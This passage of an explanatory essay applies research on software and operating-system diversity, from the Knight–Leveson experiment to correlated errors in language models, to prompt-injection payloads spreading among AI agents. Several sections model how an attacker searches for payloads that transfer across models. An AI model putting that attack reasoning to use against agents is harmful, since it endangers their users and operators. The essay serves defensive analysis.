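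Forrest and colleagues demonstrated the idea against a buffer overflow. In this attack, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, and the attacker sends more than fits. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the address the program will jump to next, which the attacker replaces with one that leads to hostile code. To do this, the attacker has to know how far the overwritten address is from the start of the input. They disrupted a simple attack by randomising the amount of memory allocated around the input, which made that distance unpredictable.

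eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft later adopted a related approach, announcing randomisation for Windows Vista in March 2006, and that Geer felt a sense of "total vindication" at the company's direction. The move supported his case for diversity, but it did nothing to reduce Microsoft's market share, and Geer still considered the monoculture just as risky. Randomisation also leaves the flaw in every copy, so an attack that does not depend on the randomised detail will work on all of them. A later section covers similar attempts with prompts.

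### How many flaws operating systems share

The Geer argument depends on different operating systems having different flaws. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues checked this in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), using records from the US National Vulnerability Database. They took 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011 in eleven server operating systems and counted how many affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

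They also made a separate count for a server with no unnecessary applications and no local or remote logins, which an attacker can reach only by sending it data over the network. This count is more relevant to worms. The table gives the shared flaws for some of the pairs as a fraction of all the flaws in whichever system had fewer.

| Pair | All flaws | Network flaws, without applications |
|---|---|---|
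| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 of 334 (84%) | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 of 495 (54%) | 85 of 138 (62%) |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 of 153 (37%) | 33 of 62 (53%) |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 of 213 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 of 426 (4%) | 6 of 69 (9%) |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 2 of 444 (0.5%) | 1 of 69 (1%) |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

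Operating systems from different families, such as Red Hat and Windows, shared almost no flaws, while those from the same family shared many because they shared code. Debian and Red Hat come from separate organisations, but nearly a third of Debian's flaws were also in Red Hat because both are versions of Linux. Using two suppliers therefore gave much less protection than expected when their systems came from the same family.

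Garcia and colleagues emphasise that the number of shared flaws falls sharply when they exclude applications and local attacks. But the total number of flaws also falls, and in most of the pairs above the shared fraction rises. The fraction matters more for the spread of a worm, because it indicates how likely an exploit for one system is to work on the other.

The table gives only a rough indication of how often exploits transfer. It could overstate transfer because the database records flaws, not working exploits, and the same flaw may need a different exploit on each system. The average also hides differences between flaws. If one flaw in a hundred is common to two systems, an attacker who finds that one may be able to cross between them every time. Over the whole period, only seven of the network flaws affected four or more systems, but three of those let a remote attacker take control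 of the machine.

Garcia and colleagues cite a less encouraging analysis by Rajnovic of 2,356 vulnerability notes from the US government's computer emergency team, in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That analysis included all kinds of products, many of which may have shared components.

### Making neighbours differ

Even when two software packages share no flaws, how far a worm can spread depends on which computers run which package. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated this as a graph colouring problem. Each computer is a point, each line joins two computers in regular contact, and each software package is a colour. The aim is to minimise the lines between points of the same colour, because a worm that exploits only one package can spread only along those lines.

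Suppose that six computers, A to F, form a ring in which each exchanges email with the two beside it. A, B, C and F run email program 1, while D and E run program 2. A worm that exploits program 1 and starts on B can reach A and C, and then F through A, so it infects four computers. A simple procedure improves on this:

1. Each computer in turn asks its neighbours what they run, and switches if both run the same program as it does. A has program 1 on both sides, so it switches to program 2. The worm on B can now reach only C.
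2. No other computer has two matching neighbours, so the rule makes no further changes. B still matches C, and D still matches E.
3. C switches to program 2 anyway, although only one of its neighbours matches it. It now differs from B but matches D.
4. D now has program 2 on both sides, so it switches to program 1. Every computer differs from both its neighbours, and a worm that exploits only one program can't leave the computer where it starts.

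Three computers now run each program. If A, B and C ran program 1 and D, E and F ran program 2, the shares would be the same, but a worm could infect three computers. The formula for R in the previous section gives the same value for both arrangements because it assumes random contact.

O'Donnell and Sethu designed several algorithms for this task that run on the computers themselves, without a central planner. They simulated them on a network reconstructed from email logs at their university. They also considered an attacker who interferes with the assignment. In the ring, for instance, an infected computer could misreport which program it runs, so that its neighbour chooses the vulnerable one. Algorithms that combined several assignment strategies withstood attacks better than any single strategy.

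In a later paper, *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, O'Donnell and Sethu measured the epidemic threshold, which is how infectious a worm must be to keep spreading on a given network. Assigning software at random raised the threshold, and assigning it by algorithm raised it further. They found this on both a map of part of the internet's backbone and an artificial random network.

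Colouring requires more programs when a computer's contacts also contact one another. Three computers that all email one another need three programs, and a team of ten in which everyone writes to everyone would need ten. In his doctoral thesis, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, O'Donnell acknowledges that there are few interchangeable packages and presents colouring as a way to get more out of them. Operators of agents also have few models to choose from. They could still use colouring if they know which agents read one another's reports, and it would require little beyond the planning.

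### Specialists and generalists

In the cases where diversity worked, the attacker depended on something that only some hosts had. Strains of rice blast can infect only certain varieties, and a worm written for a flaw in Windows code usually fails on Linux. Race T did serious damage only to corn with the Texas cytoplasm. The older race of the same fungus, race O, was a minor problem only because it was mild. It attacks corn with either type of cytoplasm, so a mixture of the two would not have slowed it.

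The evidence on generalist parasites is less clear than this example suggests. Ekroth and colleagues found that host diversity protected against parasites regardless of their host range. This may not contradict the theory, because host range normally refers to the number of species a parasite can infect, and the mixtures in these studies varied the genetic types within one species. A parasite that infects many species may still infect some types within each species more easily than others. A true generalist for this purpose would infect every type in the mixture equally well, which corresponds to a t of 1.

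Different operating systems can share a flaw. A 2008 flaw in the handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, affected six of the eleven operating systems that Garcia and colleagues studied, including versions of Windows and BSD. It let an attacker disable a machine but not take it over. Another flaw, in a widely used program for looking up internet addresses, affected three Linux systems and two versions of Windows. Mixing the affected systems would not have contained an attack on either flaw, because the weakness was in a component or protocol that they all used.

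Language models share a weakness of this kind because they do not reliably separate instructions from data. If payloads mainly exploit that weakness, a mix of models will protect agents about as well as a mix of Windows versions protects servers. The protection could approach that of combining Windows with Linux only if most payloads depend on quirks of a single model.

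## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its successors

Debian and Red Hat share flaws because they share code. Advocates of N-version programming relied on the expectation that programs written from scratch by different people would have unrelated flaws, since they have no code in common. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, of the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, published an experiment that tested this.

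### The claim and the task

A three-version system with a majority vote fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the probability of this for versions that fail independently. If each version fails on a fraction p of inputs, the system fails on a fraction

3p² − 2p³

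If p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, so adding two versions would cut failures more than 300-fold.

Advocates concluded from figures like these that developers could accept less reliable versions, because voting would compensate for their failures, and that testers could compare two versions with each other instead of working out the right answer to every test. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Earlier experiments had found mistakes that several versions shared, but according to Knight and Leveson, none had a design that could test independence statistically.

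Knight and Leveson's task came from an aerospace company and was a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers by rules supplied with the input to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no values, including the intermediate results. Researchers at another institute had already used the task and found ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson corrected before they began.

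Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult reference books, as separate companies would. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. They logged an average of about 48 hours reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it.

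Before admitting a version to the experiment, Knight and Leveson ran it on 200 random inputs. They used a different set for each version because they wanted to study shared faults, and testing every version on the same inputs would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which the earlier researchers had tested on several million cases. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the reference, or if it crashed. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so if such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million inputs cover about twenty years of use.

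### How often the versions failed together

Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average was 702 failures per million inputs, but that version accounted for half of all failures, and the median version failed only 97 times.

On 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together:

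| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would occur even if the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for the observed failure rates of the versions. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

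P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails, is the sum, over all 27 versions, of each version's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the other 26 all succeed. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

For these versions it comes to 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This blog post also discusses a recent rerun of the experiment with programs written by language models.

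The count would vary somewhat from one set of a million inputs to the next, with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of inputs and P is the probability just calculated. This is about 11, so any count between 105 and 150 would have been unremarkable. By Knight and Leveson's calculation, the actual count of 1,255 was 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction. If the versions were independent, a count more than 2.33 standard deviations too high would occur in only 1% of such experiments, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though the evidence was much stronger than that level suggests. Shape of Code points out that the approximation they used is unreliable when failure probabilities are close to zero, but the gap is far too large for this to matter.

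Versions written at different universities failed on the same inputs, even though the students at the two universities had no contact. Knight and Leveson published a table of these joint failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

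Other pairs overlapped much less. Version 24 failed 260 times, never on the same input as a Virginia version. Version 22, which failed most often, shared at most 52 of its 9,656 failures with any one Virginia version. The average excess of coincident failures, roughly tenfold, therefore combines pairs that often failed together with pairs that never did. The overlap could also differ by direction. Version 20 failed 936 times, and version 8 failed on only about a third of those inputs. A transfer fraction between two language models can differ by direction in the same way, and a test in one direction would miss this.

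### Shared mistakes and shared inputs

The programs contained 45 faults, and in a preliminary analysis Knight and Leveson found that about half of them involved two or more programs. Two of their examples show that the same mistake can have quite different effects.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but a computer rounds its results, and in borderline cases the rounding changes the answer. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

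Another mistake concerned three points on a straight line. The angle measured at one of the points is then either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the failures to their causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors were apparently different but still produced correlated failures. They attribute these failures to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

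Suppose three radar points lie almost on a line. One program might misjudge the angle they form, while another measures the angle correctly but miscalculates the circle through them. Both programs would fail on the same input, even though a reviewer comparing them would find no common mistake.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps that Knight and Paul Ammann made of where some of the faulty programs failed. They varied two of the input coordinates, held the rest fixed, and marked every combination that gave a wrong output. The failures formed solid patches rather than scattered points. One patch was visible on a grid with points 0.2 apart, while another was so small that they needed points a millionth apart. Two programs fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if different mistakes produced the patches. Ammann and Knight also found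 that shifting the radar points slightly and running the same program again could avoid a failure, although how reliably this worked varied widely between faults.

These findings limit what anyone can learn by inspecting designs. Even if an operator confirms that two models have different architectures and safety training, the same unusual inputs could still defeat both.

### The objections

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an early proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

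Avizienis wrote that the results measured the quality of "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students. The students in the latest UCLA experiment had worked in pairs and been paid, over a summer, but Knight and Leveson saw no reason why this would make them less likely to make the same mistakes. One participant in Knight and Leveson's own experiment had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's program failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none.

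That is a single case. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes better evidence, from a project in which teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification. Five of the faults were in only one version, but two were each in two versions. Professionals may therefore make fewer of the mistakes that Knight and Leveson's students made, but they still share some. The objection casts more doubt on the size of the 1986 result than on its direction.

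The critics also blamed the specification, which was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for the one in UCLA's six-language experiment. Knight and Leveson's reply seems convincing. They said their specification was short because it stated what the program had to do and left the method to the programmer. The UCLA document prescribed algorithms, and the UCLA researchers had acknowledged that parts of it were too detailed and reduced diversity.

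Programmers who work from the same specification may also inherit its errors, and in many experiments they did. In one that Bishop reviews, specification errors accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson, however, judged that none of the common faults in their experiment came from an ambiguity or omission in the specification. The cosine mistake, for instance, came from a poor understanding of computer arithmetic. If they were right, a better specification would not have made their versions fail independently.

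Avizienis's most important claim was that a rigorous development method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph added that 200 test cases were too few. Knight and Leveson responded that the students had tested their own programs thoroughly and that the 200 cases were used only to decide which programs to admit to the experiment. Their programs were also more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of these, run by Kelly, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

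Later evidence partly favours the critics on this point. Lyu helped run UI/Rockwell, a flight-control experiment with a stricter development process and two rounds of acceptance testing. Bishop reports that 11 of its 12 versions had no known faults at the end. No fault appeared in more than two versions, whereas one fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in four. A careful process evidently leaves fewer shared faults, mainly because it leaves fewer faults of any kind. However, nobody showed that the remaining failures were independent.

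The critics at UCLA thought their six-language experiment had demonstrated this, because only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this counts faults in the code, while a voter compares outputs. Their own programs had failed together because of faults that looked nothing alike, so programs with few identical faults can still have many coincident failures. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure data that would settle the matter.

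Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. If three versions give three different wrong answers, the voter notices the disagreement, and he did not count this as a system failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. Whether their reply is fair depends on the application. In a Swedish railway system that they describe in the 1986 paper, the signals turn red if two programs disagree, which is inconvenient but safe. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop most of its functions. Joseph's objection therefore holds for systems that can stop safely, and Knight and Leveson's count overstates the danger in those systems.

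### An unusual choice of problem

Knight and Leveson had always said that their conclusion applied to one problem and might not extend to others. Bishop gives a specific reason to think this problem was unusually bad for diversity.

He calls the mechanism error masking. Suppose a program must answer yes if at least one of several conditions holds, and it wrongly evaluates one of them as false. If another condition is true, the answer is still yes, so the mistake can change the output only when all the others are false. The problem, not the program, determines which inputs make them false, so two versions with unrelated internal errors will tend to fail on the same inputs.

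Bishop measures this by dividing the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. If the internal errors are independent, the ratio is approximately 1/P₀, where P₀ here is the probability that a correct program answers no. If the correct answer is no for one input in twenty, two versions will fail together about twenty times as often as expected, however rare their errors are.

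The launch problem contains many steps of this kind, and Bishop estimates that masking could raise joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred. The observed excess was a factor of about ten, so masking could account for much of the result, although some of the shared mistakes were clearly real.

Bishop's colleagues also measured joint failures for every pair of faults in early versions of the reactor protection programs. Some pairs caused failures together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, and others far less often. The strongest negative correlations came from pairs in which one program could fail only by answering 1 and the other only by answering 0. The two programs never failed together, because the right answer could not be both 0 and 1. Dependence can therefore help the designer, but the designer would have to know which wrong answer each version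 tends to give.

### The NASA experiment

A further experiment, sponsored by NASA, provided a check using a problem with little scope for masking. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program that has to identify which of a set of motion sensors are faulty, then calculate acceleration from the rest. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the results in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

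The team included both Knight and Kelly, who was one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the team ran the versions on 921,000 inputs and again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. This weakens the argument that the 1986 result came from one programming problem or one laboratory's methods.

Bishop attributes most of the joint failures to nearly identical faults, which arose when programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. There were also two dissimilar faults in the part of the program that identifies broken sensors. Both tended to cause errors when a sensor's status changed, so the versions failed together in bursts. As with the missile programs, the same inputs triggered otherwise unrelated mistakes.

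The argument continued for years. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described reliability and fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the critics, and Vouk had worked on the NASA experiment.

### How much several versions gain

Versions can fail together more often than independence predicts and still do so rarely. The counts of joint failures in the 1986 experiment can be used to calculate how often a group of three versions would have failed. When k of the 27 versions fail on an input, a group of three fails if it includes at least two of those k. Averaged over all 2,925 possible groups, this gives about 37 failures per million inputs, compared with 702 for the average single version, so three versions were about 19 times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three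 would have had about 1.1 failures per million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times over a single version.

Bishop gives comparable figures for two other experiments:

| Experiment | Average reduction in failures with three versions | Variation between groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 19-fold | At least 11% never failed |
| NASA | 4-fold | 60% to 80% never failed, but about 10% cut failures by a fifth or less |
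| UI/Rockwell, after one acceptance test | 13-fold | At least 68% never failed |

The NASA figure is uncertain. The failure rates in Knight and Leveson's 1990 reply, 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, imply a 30-fold reduction. Bishop's lower figure is probably better, because he was writing after the final publication and calls his estimate statistically unbiased. For UI/Rockwell, the reduction rises to 58-fold if the voting system also corrects the internal state of versions that have gone wrong.

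The average result in the NASA experiment hides large differences between groups of three versions. Most groups outvoted every failure, but a few were hardly better than a single program because two or three of their versions had the same fault. Someone who commissioned three versions would not know which kind of group they had without testing them together.

Comparing voting groups with the average single version also favors voting. In the 1986 experiment, one poor program accounted for half the failures, and much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting it. The average group of three was only about 2.6 times as reliable as the median version, which failed 97 times. Six versions never failed, so voting would have been unnecessary if the experimenters had been able to pick one of them in advance.

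Voting also helps less when the versions are bad. In Kelly's experiment, where the average version failed on 27% of inputs, groups of three still failed on 20%. Bishop calculates the chance that a group of three never fails, supposing that each version has a probability q of containing no faults and assuming pessimistically that any two faulty versions will sometimes fail together. The group then never fails only if at least two of its versions are faultless, which has probability q²(3 − 2q). This is no better than using one version when q is 0.5, and worse when q is lower. Three versions reduce the risk of failure to about a third of a single version's when q is 0.9, and to about a thirtieth when q is 0.99. Bishop concludes that diversity cannot replace careful quality control, since it helps most when the programs are already good.

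### Larger collections of programs

These experiments involved at most 27 versions, because having many people write the same program is expensive. Van der Meulen and Revilla avoided the expense by using programs already written for a competition on the Online Judge, a website that publishes programming problems, accepts solutions from anyone and checks them automatically. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs for a single specification. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), drew on more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 specifications.

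With so many programs, researchers can test whether a result holds across different problems, which no earlier experiment could do. But they have less control over how contestants wrote the programs, and cannot easily check that each contestant worked alone.

In an earlier paper on pairs of programs, van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) argued that similar mistakes limit what a second version can add. They still considered the case for diversity strong, because the possible gain appeared greater than anyone could achieve by trying to write one highly reliable program. The comparison with a single program matters because the money spent on a second version could pay for more testing instead. Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that almost none of the university experiments made that comparison.

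### Why a clean test proves little

The loss of independence matters most where the required failure rate is too low to measure. US aviation rules require that critical systems fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated that testing a single system to that standard would take more than 100,000 years. Independence had seemed to make such long tests unnecessary, because engineers could test each version to a modest level and multiply the failure probabilities.

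Experiments cannot justify multiplying the versions' failure rates as if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but in this example the true rate is once in ten million. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, so the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and rate the system as several hundred times more reliable than it was.

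Transfer tests on language models have a smaller version of this problem. If a hundred representative payloads made for one model all fail on another, the true transfer rate could still be as high as 3%. An attacker who can try thousands of payloads before sending one has a good chance of finding a payload that works on both models.

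## Why separately built programs and models fail on the same inputs

The programs in the 1986 experiment failed together even though their programmers had worked separately and had often made different mistakes. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers at NASA, had published a model that explains how this can happen. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they showed that whenever some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

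### Inputs of unequal difficulty

If everyone who could write a program to a certain specification did so, some proportion of the programs would fail on any given input x. Eckhardt and Lee write this proportion as θ(x). It is zero or close to zero on an easy input, but it might be 0.3 on an input that exposes a common misunderstanding.

To build a two-version system, we pick two programs at random from this population and run both on a random input. Each program fails on input x with probability θ(x). Because we picked them independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Overall, one version fails with probability E[θ] and both fail together with probability E[θ²], where E is the average over all inputs.

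Independence would require the two to fail together with probability (E[θ])². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero if θ is the same for every input and positive otherwise. Two versions therefore fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, and noted that engineers who multiply failure rates implicitly assume it.

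Separately built programs can fail together for the same reason that two coins can both land tails more often than independence predicts. In this example, each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another, and we choose the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of trials. The true figure is 26%, the average of 16% (40% × 40%) and 36% (60% × 60%). Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it more likely that we are in the 60% condition. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

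The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. If θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, a single version fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently (once in a million). A majority vote among three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on each input, which is 0.028 on the hard inputs and 0.00028 overall. Voting therefore cuts failures less than fourfold, compared with more than 300-fold if failures were independent.

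Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, so they tried plausible values. In one example, the average version failed on about two inputs in 10,000, and no more than a tenth of the programs failed on any one input. A voting system would need seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently. Adding versions can even make a system less reliable on an input where more than half of all programs fail, because a larger group is more likely to contain a failing majority.

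Eckhardt and Lee warn that rare failures need not be nearly independent. In the worked example, the versions are quite reliable, but their failures are strongly dependent. If θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, were 0.4 on every input, the versions would fail independently even though they would be almost useless.

The result is also an average over all possible pairs of versions. Two particular versions can fail on entirely different inputs, as some pairs did in the 1986 experiment.

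### From coincident failure to transfer

In the worked example, a version picked at random fails with probability 0.001. If another version has failed on the same input, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the probability rises to 0.1. In general, this conditional probability is E[θ²]/E[θ].

It is closely related to the transfer fraction. Replace the programs with language models and the inputs with payloads, and let θ be the proportion of models that obey a given payload. To keep things simple, assume that a model either always obeys a particular payload or never does. An attacker tries random payloads on model A until one works. That payload has a success rate of 100% on A, and its expected success rate on another model from the same population is

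t = E[θ²]/E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

If a payload works on A only some of the time, t is somewhat higher than this formula gives.

Failures can be far from independent even when t is low. In the worked example, joint failures are a hundred times as common as independence predicts, but t is only 0.1. By the earlier calculation, seven equally common models would be enough to stop an exploit with an R0 of 4. If each model instead obeyed 40% of payloads, and joint failures were only twice as common as independence predicts, t would be 0.8 and no number of models would stop the exploit. The excess over independence, which software researchers usually report, is therefore a poor guide to how far an exploit could spread.

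### What an attacker's search does

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, each with a fixed frequency, but an attacker changes those frequencies. Even if the attacker writes payloads more or less at random and keeps whatever works, the payloads kept will tend to have a high θ, because those are the most likely to work.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 for 1% of payloads, 0.9 for one payload in 10,000 and 0 for the rest. The attacker tests each payload on several models and keeps only those that work on all of them. After n successes, the chance that a payload works on one more model is E[θⁿ⁺¹]/E[θⁿ]:

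| Models on which the payload has already worked | Chance that it works on another |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 80% |

On average, an attacker would have to try about 12,000 payloads to find one that works on three models. That would be tedious by hand but feasible for a program.

More searching cannot raise the chance of success on another model above the highest θ of any payload. If θ never exceeds 0.1, a payload that has worked on ten models still has at most a 10% chance of working on an eleventh. The danger from a well-equipped attacker therefore depends on whether nearly universal payloads exist, which cannot be determined from the average transfer rate.

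An attacker who keeps adjusting a payload to suit one model may end up exploiting a quirk of that model, and the payload may then transfer to other models less well than one written by hand.

### Versions built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Eckhardt and Lee had drawn every version from one population, so the same inputs were hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller considered versions developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure proportions for methods A and B, one version from each will fail together with probability

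E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, each method has a θ of 0.1 on 1% of inputs. If both methods find the same inputs hard, the joint failure rate is one in 10,000, as before. If half of the hard inputs coincide, it is one in 20,000 and t is 0.05. If none coincide, the two versions never fail together. But independent versions would fail together only once in a million inputs, so almost all of the benefit comes from removing the positive covariance. Negative covariance is more valuable when failures are common. Two models that each obey 40% of payloads would both obey 16% of them under independence, and negative covariance could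 in principle reduce that to zero.

The formula also explains why payloads can transfer more often in one direction than the other. Payloads that work on A succeed on B at an average rate of E[θ_A θ_B]/E[θ_A], while those that work on B succeed on A at an average rate of E[θ_A θ_B]/E[θ_B]. If ten times as many payloads work on B as on A, a payload that works on A is ten times as likely to work on B as a payload that works on B is to work on A.

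Littlewood and Miller also noticed that the choice of program and the choice of input play matching roles in the mathematics. A failure is evidence both that the input is hard and that the program is bad. We therefore learn little about whether a payload will work on other models when it works on one that obeys almost anything. A transfer test that starts from weak models can make transfer look rarer than it would be for payloads that had defeated a strong model.

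For language models, a method counts as different if it changes which texts are hard to resist. A new system prompt probably changes this only a little. A model from another company is more likely to change it, particularly if the company collected its own data and developed its own training against injections. Gradient Institute recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and models with meaningfully different training lineages. A rule that stops an agent from sending customer data to outside addresses works the same way however persuasive the payload is. The rule can still fail, for example if the payload uses a route it doesn't cover, but such failures have little to do with what makes a text persuasive to a language model.

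*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen if several companies trained their models to resist the same published collection of attacks. Each model would become safer, but the attacks that still worked might increasingly be the same across models.

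### Shared errors on ordinary questions

Researchers can estimate θ for language models by giving many models the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) analyzed 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong, so the estimated θ for those questions is 1. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. Some of these questions may have a mistake in the answer key, which would also make good models agree on an answer marked wrong.

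The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took answers from two public leaderboards and recorded how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
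| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guessing would predict. More accurate models agreed more. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

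These percentages cover only the questions both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often that happens. Two models could fail together on only one question in a thousand and still give the same wrong answer every time they did. The spread of an exploit depends on how often the second model fails when the first has failed, which these agreement rates do not measure.

In a hiring simulation in the same paper, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions. Each simulated firm then ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings of 20 firms were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors may not explain all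 of the excess. Still, 20 firms choosing their models separately gave applicants far fewer independent chances than 20 unrelated rankings would have.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that takes into account both when models fail and which wrong answers they choose. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

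κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely. Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

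Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models naturally agree more often.

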